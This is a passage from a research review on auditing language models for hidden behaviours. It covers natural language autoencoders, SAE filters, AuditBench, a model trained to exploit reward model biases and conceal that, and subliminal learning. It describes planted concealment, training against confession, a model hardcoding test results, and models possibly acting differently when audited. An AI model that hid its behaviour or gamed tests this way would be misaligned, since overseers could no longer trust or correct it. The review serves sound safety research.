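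### What a reader can recover from a description

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a trustworthy description. Suppose someone swaps the words "date" and "price" in everything an NLA writes, and swaps them back before the reconstructor reads the text. The FVE stays the same, but the text misleads a human reader wherever either word appears. The proof only shows that such an NLA is possible. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that comes closer to real training. They started one NLA from implausible summaries, and it ended with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version. A language model judged 0.7% of this NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard version's.

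Denamganaï then tested what readers can recover. For about 95 conversations with each of two models, a language model wrote short true statements about the conversation. It also wrote up to eight false versions of each, with one or two details changed. Another language model read the NLA's description and tried to pick out the true statement. Since careful guessing can give a reader some success, Denamganaï repeated each test with a description from the wrong conversation and used the result as a floor. If *A* is the share of false versions that the reader ranks below the true one, and *A*₀ is the floor, the gain is

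$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

With descriptions from Qwen's NLA, the reader scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, which is 12% of the possible improvement over the floor. The figure was about 25% for Gemma and nearly 100% when the reader saw the conversation itself. When the false options came from other conversations, the reader scored 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions. The descriptions therefore convey what a conversation is about but lose most of its details.

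A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, also recovered few of these details. They may be hard to extract from a single activation by any method, so the loss may not come from putting the activation into words.

A second experiment separates the two possibilities better. The models answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A linear probe on the activation could partly distinguish these cases. On two sets of questions, it scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. The descriptions of the activations covered the question and its topic, but none of the 465 for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Readers of the descriptions gained at most 8% over their floors.

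"The model followed the professor's hint" is a plain English sentence, so missing words did not cause this failure. The result supports the tool view, because the activation contained the information and English could express it, but the NLA left it out. The test is limited, though, because both NLAs are for small models and Denamganaï used descriptions from only one position in each prompt. Descriptions from other positions may have mentioned the hint. The probe also had labelled examples of the two cases, while the NLA was given no indication that hints mattered.

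### When longer training makes descriptions less useful

Too little training does not seem to explain all omissions of this kind. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of joint training, and every audit-related score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. They got worse at indicating when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. Scores for telling whether a hint had misled the model hardly changed.

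Bazzani and Mossing consider three reasons why a description might lack useful information. First, the activation may not contain it, as they suspect for the effect of hints. Denamganaï's probes suggest that it can, although in other models and on a different task. Second, the activation may contain the information, but it may do little for reconstruction. Because the description has limited length, details that help reconstruction more would then replace it as training continues. That would explain why scores fell for historical periods and mathematics. Third, the verbalizer may need more training where scores were still rising.

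The crowding-out explanation gives reason to doubt that a higher FVE will eventually expose machine-only concepts. A rare distinction barely affects FVE, so the training that raises FVE may remove that distinction from the descriptions before an auditor sees it.

Changes to the method helped more than extra rounds did. Bazzani and Mossing supplied the verbalizer with activations from many layers and a summary of those at earlier positions. At the end of training, they also rewarded claims that another model could verify. Most scores improved, including the accuracy of claims about the text. But when they applied this reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. It described a text about an event of a university's Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Like an overly broad feature label, such a description is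 hard to fault but of little help to an auditor.

### Giving the model a new word

NLAs have to describe a concept with existing words, but another approach is to create a new word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommended this in the position paper that sets out the limit view, and *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested it in detail.

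To teach the model a new word, the researchers add one input embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word) and train only those numbers. Each training example combines a question and a request for "a ~concept answer", where "~concept" stands for the new word, with an answer that shows the concept. They tested this on Gemma-3-4B with seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, using 2,100 examples for each.

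They then asked the model what the new word meant, and it could often produce a definition even though it had never seen one. They checked definitions with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the prompt with the definition and measures whether the model behaves the same way. The table shows how far each kind of wording moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%). A stronger model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a dozen questions about the word.

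| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the long descriptions did almost as well as the new words (83% against 92%), while the best synonyms reached only 39%. This favours the tool view, since a paragraph can mostly replace a missing word. The fourth concept was an exception. The model's description captured less than a third of the effect, even though any person could define the concept as "use the word *like* very often".

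A high score does not guarantee a correct description either. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but its instructions were to reply with random words or strings of characters, refuse to engage and make spelling mistakes. Following these instructions produces wrong answers, but an auditor who read them would expect gibberish and might overlook a fluent answer that contains a false fact. Plug-in evaluation therefore shares a weakness with reconstruction. Both can show that a text has the right effect on a model without showing that the text is accurate.

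### The word "lack"

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". Hewitt at first took this for a failure, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

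Hewitt and colleagues define a machine-only synonym as a word that looks odd or unrelated to people but reliably causes a given behaviour in a model. In Gemma, the word "lack" covered about 65% of the distance to the single-sentence training examples. Not every odd word worked, since "record", which Gemma also suggested, had no effect.

"Lack" is used here as a machine-only synonym for "brief" rather than to express a machine-only concept, since everyone has the concept of brevity. This use of the word is unfamiliar, but a person might still guess that "a lack answer" would be a meagre one. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and may share training data, so the result is weak evidence about models from other companies.

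Machine-only synonyms still matter for audits that rely on a model's own words. If a model used "lack" to describe an internal state associated with short answers, an auditor might look for missing information or feelings of deprivation and never think of short answers. The same could happen inside an NLA, where one model writes the text and another reads it. The paraphrase and translation tests might not reveal this, because a model that paraphrases or translates the text might preserve the peculiar association.

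One concept that Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma has no ordinary word. It covers answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. After training on a new word for the concept, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked, compared with 28% when it saw only a few examples in the prompt. A person can easily understand the definition but probably could not pick out the answers it covers. Hewitt leaves open whether models will be equally good at describing concepts less closely tied to words, and the seven concepts in the table are not enough to settle that.

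The method also needs examples to train on. Someone could train a word on the model's answers to the 300 refund messages and ask the model what the word means, but only after collecting those messages.

### Describing neurons in a monkey's brain

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brains. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) asked whether short descriptions can capture what makes individual neurons in macaque visual cortex respond. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate stage.

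One study used a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings from real neurons to predict how each one responds to a picture. For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. A language model read detailed captions of these pictures and proposed what excites the neuron and what suppresses it. An image generator then drew new pictures from the proposals, and the twin predicted the responses to them.

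For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the pictures of what should excite the neuron drove its predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random photographs did so for only about 10%. Pictures of what should suppress the neuron worked for 97.6%. In V1, the descriptions of exciting pictures did about as well, but the descriptions of suppressing pictures worked for only 56%. Lad and colleagues suggest that some V1 features may be too fine to describe in words.

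Even if V1 neurons are hard to describe in words, people can understand them in other ways. Neuroscientists have long described V1 neurons with a formula, the Gabor function, which specifies a small patch of light and dark stripes at a certain angle and spacing. An auditor could likewise accept a formula or a picture when a sentence can't describe part of a model's internal state. The comparison between V1 and V4 is also imperfect, because the V1 pictures were in greyscale and the V4 pictures were in colour.

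These results are encouraging for the tool view, because nobody designed V4 neurons to match English phrases. But the descriptions, like most feature labels, are based on the examples that drew the most extreme responses, and the test checks only whether the descriptions can be used to produce strong or weak responses. The label "curved orange shapes" could pass even if the neuron responds to something else in ordinary scenes. The responses to the new pictures are also predictions from the twin, not recordings from a monkey. And monkeys have eyes similar to ours and see much the same world, so their neurons are an easier test than a language model's activations.

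### Expressing, finding and learning a concept

An audit report can fail to convey a concept because no reasonably short text expresses it, because the tool doesn't find a text that does, or because the reader can't learn the concept from the text. Arguments about the limits of language often treat these problems as one, but some experiments can distinguish them.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) treats expressing a concept and finding it as separate problems. Gong and colleagues gave five models 2,400 sentences to complete, each requiring the model to infer a concept the sentence did not name. For example, to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a model must infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". Existing tools that read single tokens from an activation might show only "black". Gong and colleagues use such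 fragments to propose whole phrases, then score each phrase by how well its representation matches the activation.

When the researchers added the right phrase to the list of candidates, the method ranked it among the top ten for 80% to 99% of sentences, depending on the model and the version of the method. When the method had to generate the phrase itself, it did so for 23% to 62%. The phrases were ordinary English and the activations matched them well, so most of the failures came from the search. The method would presumably do worse on concepts without an established name, because its candidates are phrases to which the model assigns a high probability of following the first fragment.

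Chess provides the best evidence on learning. Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. For many positions, they compared AlphaZero's activations along the line of play it chose with those along lines it rejected, and treated each direction that consistently separated the two as a candidate concept. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of the network could learn from example positions, and dropped those that activations from human games explained as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games did.

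Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated some of the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, they tried new positions with the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, with no names or definitions for the concepts. If they learned the concepts, they did so without anyone putting them into words. The evidence that they learned them is suggestive but thin, because there were only four players, each saw few positions, and there was no untrained control group. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from learning that AlphaZero tends to prefer moves that look unnatural to people. The researchers had also selected concepts for being teachable,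 so the result does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

An auditor could try to learn a nameless feature in the same way, by guessing which messages activate it and then checking. For the refund model, this might work even if every label had failed. But it would take hours for a single feature, and an SAE can have 100,000 of them. The auditor would also need to convey the concept to the people who decide what to do about the model, and sorted examples may be the only way to do that.

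## What auditing experiments have found and missed

Auditing experiments test all the steps of an audit together, from the choice of prompts to the final report. Researchers plant an unwanted behaviour in a model, give the model to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it. The auditors are now usually language models, which, unlike people, can repeat the test without remembering the answer.

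### One motive behind 47 habits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a test model with 47 odd habits that share a single cause involving reward models. Developers use reward models during training to score a language model's answers by predicting how people would rate them. Reward models make errors, and a language model can learn to exploit those errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the test model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained. It first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The documents listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including biases toward chocolate in recipes and against advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

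Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the motive. In later experiments, language models acting as auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text that did not. An auditor of a real model might not have the documents that caused the problem, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with an NLA and an SAE trained only on general text.

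To win, an auditor had to show that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and ran the NLA on the answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions labelled the behaviour as an example of known reward model biases. The SAE had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but auditors who used it did not find the idea that connected the biases.

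Adding chocolate to a recipe and avoiding doctors have nothing in common except that the same scorer supposedly rewards both. The biases therefore resemble an ad hoc category, such as things to take from a burning house, whose members share only a purpose. Finding more members does not necessarily reveal that purpose. The NLA did not help auditors find significantly more biases, but it did help them connect a bias to its cause.

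However, the invented documents had already stated that cause in English. The NLA began as a copy of the test model, which had learned from those documents, so its two halves could use an existing phrase. The refund model had no document explaining what its 300 messages have in common. An NLA for that model would have to work out its own description, which this test did not require.

An SAE trained on the invented documents had succeeded earlier, which suggests that this SAE failed because of a gap in its training data. Its failure does not show a limit of human categories either, because any labeller could write "reward model bias". The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew from earlier research which layer to use, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to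 guess or try several.

Access to the right text made the task much easier. Auditors who could search only the text from the first stage of training often typed "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. Auditors who could search the data from every stage did worse because they looked mainly in the later stages.

### The 14 behaviours in AuditBench

Testing on one model cannot show which tools work in general. AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either documents about it or sample conversations that showed it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, so there are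 four models per behaviour.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It could also chat with the model in every attempt. Another language model counted an attempt as a success if any guess matched the researchers' description. The table shows the success rates for some of the tools.

| Tool | What it adds | Success |
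|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion in bulk | The model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User messages in bulk | The model writes what a user might write | 53.2% |
| Forced openings in bulk | The model continues answers that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| Petri | Ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A change to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

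The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's outputs. Tools that read or change the model's activations had mixed results. They helped most with models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered average success by almost four percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

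SAEs did help auditors find some behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever the conversation turned to specific laws. Auditors found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features for regulation and criticism of government gave them ideas for what to ask about. But with two of the bulk tools, they found it in 15 of 16 attempts.

Auditors sometimes had the right evidence in words and still missed the behaviour. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditors responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. The evidence was readable and the behaviour is easy to describe in English, so neither the tool nor the language caused the failure.

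The model that became more peppy is a better example of human categories limiting an audit. Summaries of its conversations described the growing enthusiasm directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy, a familiar category in AI safety. An unfamiliar grouping might be even easier to mistake for a familiar one. Still, this was one auditor's mistake about one behaviour, and a more capable auditor might not have made it.

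### What the SAE tool discards

AuditBench's SAE tool lists the 50 most active features at each token of 50 generic prompts. If the prompts averaged 40 tokens, the auditor would have to read through 100,000 feature labels. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove most of them in two steps.

The first step removes individual features whose labels concern form instead of subject matter. The instructions list punctuation, single words, sentence boundaries and date formats, and tell the model to exclude a feature when in doubt. This step would probably remove a feature for dates or a change of tense in the refund messages, even if its label were accurate.

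In the second step, the model reads the remaining labels at each token and scores how well they fit a common theme, from 0 to 1. The tool discards every token that scores below 0.4. Suppose four labels at one token concern refunds, four concern travel and four concern surnames. No theme covers more than a third of the labels, so the tool would probably discard the token. If a behaviour depends on an unusual combination of topics, the filter is most likely to discard the tokens where that combination occurs.

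The instructions for the second step also reject features about the assistant's style of communication. Flattery and growing peppiness are styles of communication that the benchmark includes, so the filter may remove evidence of behaviours with ordinary English names as well as of machine-only concepts.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.4 by testing eleven values on 12 models. Lower values let through too much noise, and higher ones removed too many informative tokens. But the 12 models had only six behaviours between them, and five of those suit a theme filter well because they concern a definite subject, such as animal welfare or AI regulation. None of the models had a behaviour that people would fail to recognise, so the test could not measure how much the filter hinders the detection of behaviours without a theme.

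### How black-box auditors choose their prompts

Black-box tools avoid these filters, but someone still has to decide what to ask the model. In the most successful tools, a second language model writes up to 100 test inputs from a hint in ordinary language. That model is told that the planted behaviour relates to general AI safety concerns. This is a fair hint in AuditBench, but it directs the search towards problems people have already thought about.

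Results from Petri, an open-source auditing tool, show how much the starting scenarios affect what auditors find. Most of its 106 standard scenarios involve chances for high-stakes sabotage. Auditors who had summaries of Petri's conversations discovered in 41 of 64 attempts that models deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 of 64 by chatting alone. But they discovered the concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 by chatting alone. Auditors with the summaries tested Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, and spent less time exploring on their own.

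The instructions to AuditBench's auditors also rely on familiar categories. For each promising hypothesis, the auditor should try nearby values "in the same category". This works well for a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because researchers at other companies are an obvious comparison. An auditor who suspected that dates caused the refund errors would try one date, three dates or another date format, but none of these tests would lead the auditor to try a price in a sentence without a verb.

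Random sampling would avoid this problem but would need many messages. The refund model gives wrong advice on 0.3% of messages, so a random sample of 100 would have a 26% chance of including at least one error. An auditor who saw a single error among 100 answers would probably treat it as an ordinary mistake. To recognise the pattern, the auditor would need many more errors and some reason to compare them.

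*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that depends less on the choice of prompt. The researchers gave the same text to a model before and after extra training, subtracted one activation from the other, and had an NLA describe the difference. The most informative differences came from tokens before the user's message. Activations at those tokens are the same whatever the user writes, so the auditor does not need to guess the right question.

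Each test model had learned to conceal one secret word, and the method recovered that word for most of them. But Blasi Núñez and colleagues scored the descriptions by searching for the secret word itself, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method finds concepts without a name. The method might also work less well for the refund model, whose fault depends on what the customer writes and so may leave little trace in the activations before the customer's message.

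### Faults that nobody planted

Auditors have also investigated faults that nobody planted, such as early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly switching languages. One prompt mentioned vodka and received an answer in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that the word "vodka" didn't cause the switch. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when they replaced it with "champagne".

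The idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker kept appearing in the descriptions, and this led the researchers to the half-translated training examples. They had not thought of this cause beforehand, so they could hardly have asked a tool about it. If they had asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the tool could have guessed yes from the wording.

This case shows that an audit can find a cause that nobody had listed. It is less informative about machine-only concepts, because "the user's first language is Russian" is an easy idea to express. The researchers also knew something was wrong, since an answer in Russian to an English question is hard to miss. They could therefore choose transcripts that showed the fault. An auditor of the refund model would first have to notice that some of the advice was wrong.

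In another case from the same audit, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator that wrongly returned 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had worked out the answer in advance and noticed the mismatch, and they found no sign that it had planned to deceive anyone. A second method, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an answer, also indicated that the model had computed 491 beforehand. An auditor who only searched the descriptions for the word "deception" might have reported a much more serious problem.

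Sheshadri and colleagues found an accidental fault in AuditBench when they had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the audited model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. Almost all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was an error in the data for that training, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

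This discovery favours the tool view. The researchers had no category for the fault beforehand, but an open-ended search found it and they could describe it in a few words. However, the fault was common and visible in every affected transcript. The search also flagged other behaviours, which occurred less than 1% of the time when the researchers tried to reproduce them. Sheshadri and colleagues think these may have been chance events, but a fault that depends on exact wording could also appear this rarely unless researchers repeat the original prompt word for word.

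### Traits carried by lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a behaviour from data that means nothing to people. They told one model, the teacher, that it loves owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. Then they trained another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists and asked it to name its favourite animal.

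According to Nature Asia, student models named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Students of a misaligned teacher also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The lists that carry the trait, such as "845, 778, 982", would not make a reader think of owls, but the trait itself, a preference for owls, is simple to describe in English. An auditor would probably miss the problem by reading the training data but could find it by asking the student about animals.

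Even the pattern that carries a trait from teacher to student can be partly described. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that counted how often a teacher began with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers with those frequencies. Students trained on the new lists still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect. A table of frequencies therefore accounts for much of the transfer, although a person reading the table would see nothing to suggest a favourite animal.

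A language model can link certain numbers with certain animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which raising the probability of "owl" also raised the probability of "087", and a prompt containing "087" could make the model favour owls. No person would group "owl" with "087", yet the grouping affects the model's behaviour. This is some of the best evidence that models have groupings people don't, but it does not show that a coherent concept lies behind this one, since "owl" and "087" may simply share part of the model's limited internal space.

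Amjith and colleagues also showed that an auditor can identify the trait without seeing the training data or querying the student. They measured how strongly the change in the student's weights during training pointed in the direction of each of 12,688 English words. The trait's name ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the students of a teacher that loved cats, "kitten" ranked first.

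This method can return only words on its list. It identified art styles such as "stained glass" after the researchers had added the names of 30 styles and patterns. It also ranks some word first even for a student with no trait, but comparing a student's scores with those of several trait-free students separated students with a trait from those without one almost perfectly. For a trait with no name, the method might show that something had changed, but the highest-ranking word would at best be close in meaning.

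Simple labels can also be slightly wrong. Students of a teacher that loved cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 39% for students of a teacher that hated cats and 8% for the original model. The teachers mainly passed on the topic of cats, so "loves cats" is a misleading description of what they passed on. The teacher's attitude mattered more for owls and the colour crimson, so this kind of label may fit some traits better than others.

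*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Amjith et al., 2026) reports that training a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model also affects traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more than the teacher's own trait. For example, students of teachers that preferred eagles gained more preference for hawks than for eagles. People would also consider hawks and eagles similar, so the effect spreads between traits that people can recognise as related, even though the numbers are meaningless to them.

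An auditor can still miss a trait with an obvious name by using the wrong prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Each training example began with Qwen's standard instructions. One set of students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test prompt also began with those instructions, and in 12.9% when it didn't, close to the original model's 8.9%. An auditor would have to think of varying instructions that seem unrelated to animals.

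Nief and colleagues consider the effect an artefact of LoRA, a training method that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect weakened when the added set was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Amjith and colleagues could usually still identify the trait in students with much larger sets of added weights, so it may leave traces even when it is weak. It remains unclear how often anything similar happens in ordinary training.

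### A trait with no everyday name

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether subliminal learning can pass on something that people have no name for. They generated a small neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others. A teacher model learned to imitate this network from 50,000 examples, then wrote lists of words and answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers removed every digit and every word related to the task from these texts.

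The student trained on this text learned part of the function. Its answers explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. The result depended on training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the words the teacher wrote explained none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

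The researchers found no written instructions that made an untrained model perform as well as the student. This result fits the limit view better than most findings do, because the student had learned something that a reasonable prompt apparently could not convey. The 420 parameters describe the function exactly, but reading them would not give a person a useful idea of it. The experiment did not test whether an auditor could discover the ability, which the student showed only when given the right kind of input.

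In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on number lists, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, but never on prompts with men's names or no name. A student can therefore inherit a behavior that depends on a condition, as well as a general preference. But women's names are a familiar category, and an auditor who happened to try one would have a fair chance of noticing the French.

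### Behaviours that began as descriptions

Every behaviour in AuditBench began as an English sentence. To plant a behaviour using documents, Sheshadri and colleagues had language models expand the sentence into 40,000 texts about the behaviour. To plant one using conversations, they gave the sentence to a model and had it behave as the sentence described. Neither method could have planted a behaviour that nobody had described, and the grader could not have scored one.

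The difference between the two training methods suggests that a written description makes a behaviour easier to find. The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Text completion in bulk reached 86.6% on the first group, perhaps because those models had learned to write documents about their own behaviour. The gap between the groups partly reflects the training against confession, but the bulk tools helped much less with models trained on conversations, even when those models had the milder training. Unwanted behaviours in real models may arise without anyone having written about them.

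These scores therefore measure how well auditors find behaviours that someone can already describe. They do not measure how much auditors miss for lack of a description, and nobody appears to have published a benchmark whose triggers lack names. The nearest exception is the random function, which Dubiński and colleagues could score numerically, without an English description, but they did not ask an auditor to find it. Real models may also behave differently when they detect an audit, which would make success on planted behaviours an even less certain guide to how well auditors would do on real ones.

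## An experiment that would separate category limits from tool failures

Researchers could test whether a behaviour is harder to find when its trigger has no name by planting the same harmless behaviour in many models and varying only the category of input that triggers it. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but several studies provide parts of it.

### Nearest existing work

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) sets out when a person can give a machine's internal variable a human name. It describes a name transfer game in which the person has a set of knobs, each controlling one human concept, such as the colour or shape of an object in a picture. The person turns a knob, watches the machine's variables and gives the knob's name to a variable that clearly follows the knob. This works if each variable responds to only one knob and moves steadily in one direction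 as the knob turns. A variable that responded only to temperature but jumped up and down as the temperature rose would still confuse the person.

People have knobs only for concepts they already know. For the refund messages, an auditor might have knobs for the number of dates, verb tense and spelling. The variable behind the wrong advice would change with all of them, so it would not get a name. The game would show that no human concept matches the variable, but not what the variable responds to.

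Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs that a list of human concepts is incomplete. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and tracks a traveller's distance from each Pole, expecting one distance to grow as the other shrinks. A traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both Poles at once. Depth, which is missing from the person's list, contradicts the expected relation between the two distances. The researchers call two known concepts frustrated if some unlabelled direction in the model's activations implies the opposite relation between them:

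$$\mathrm{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_{13}\,S_{23})$$

Here *Z*₁₂ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and *S*₁₃ and *S*₂₃ are their similarities to the unlabelled direction. All three give more weight to differences that affect the model's answer. In the example, *Z*₁₂ is negative because the two distances normally oppose each other. Both distances shrink with depth, so *S*₁₃ and *S*₂₃ are also negative, which makes their product positive.

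Parisini and colleagues tested the idea on sarcastic headlines and on photographs of gulls and terns. In each task, they trained one concept bottleneck model on two concepts and another on the same two plus a third. For the headlines, the first two were positive and negative sentiment, and the third was sentiment intensity. Frustration between the first two was higher when the third was missing. The evidence is modest, since the p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks and came from ten training runs with overlapping data. The researchers also already knew the missing concept and could name it. The method also needs the missing concept to cause a contradiction. If depth had no effect on the two distances, it could matter to the task without causing frustration, and the concept behind the refund errors might be just as unrelated to the concepts on an auditor's list.

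The closest benchmark is in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). *Pando* trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used one to four of ten named fields. One language model saw ten of a model's decisions and wrote down a rule, which another used to predict 90 more. For models with no training in explaining themselves, these predictions were 94.4% accurate when the hidden rule used one field and 57.2% when it used four. SAEs gave no reliable improvement. Every field had an ordinary name, so the benchmark cannot test nameless triggers, but it shows that an auditor can fail on a complicated rule even when every part of it is familiar.

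*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a concept passes from one model to another, without requiring a correct description. One model labels texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model reads the labelled texts and writes a rule that might have produced the labels, and the first model applies this rule to new texts. The score depends on how well the new labels match those from the original concept. As the models became more capable, the scores for 65 of the 1,270 concepts seemed to level off below the score for simple planted rules. Many of the 65 involve identity or social groups, such as a community's in-jokes.

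People may not struggle with the same concepts. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or well on 76% of those. Whether a concept can be passed on in words therefore depends partly on who writes and who reads them.

### Five kinds of trigger

Suppose the planted behaviour is ending an answer by recommending a walk. Models with the same kind of trigger form one arm of the experiment.

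| Arm | Example: the model recommends a walk when the message is about |
|---|---|
| Basic-level word | Dogs |
| Specialist word | Corvids (crows, ravens, jays and magpies) |
| Word in another language | Things that fit together tightly, as in the Korean *kkita* |
| Unrelated cases | Umbrellas, onions, violins or bridges |
| Nameless cluster | Something the original model treats as alike for no reason people can state |

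The auditors know about the walks and have to find out what triggers them, so they can't fail just because a friendly suggestion looked too innocent to investigate. They work on every model in both English and Korean, and in each language they use chat alone, an SAE or an NLA. These six conditions and five kinds of trigger make 30 combinations. The chat-only conditions show how much an auditor can learn by asking good questions, so researchers don't credit a tool with successes that didn't need it.

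Each model needs its own trigger, because if every model in the basic-level arm responded to dogs, the result might depend on something peculiar to dogs. Researchers would therefore need dozens of categories for each arm, and would probably have to search several languages for categories that English has no single word for.

The nameless clusters are the hardest to obtain. Researchers could run varied text through the original model, group similar activations and keep the groups that reappear with new text. Pierucci and colleagues recommend testing whether such a structure affects the model's output by altering it and comparing the result with equally large changes in random directions. They also recommend running this test on different data from the search, because a large search will turn up some striking groups by chance.

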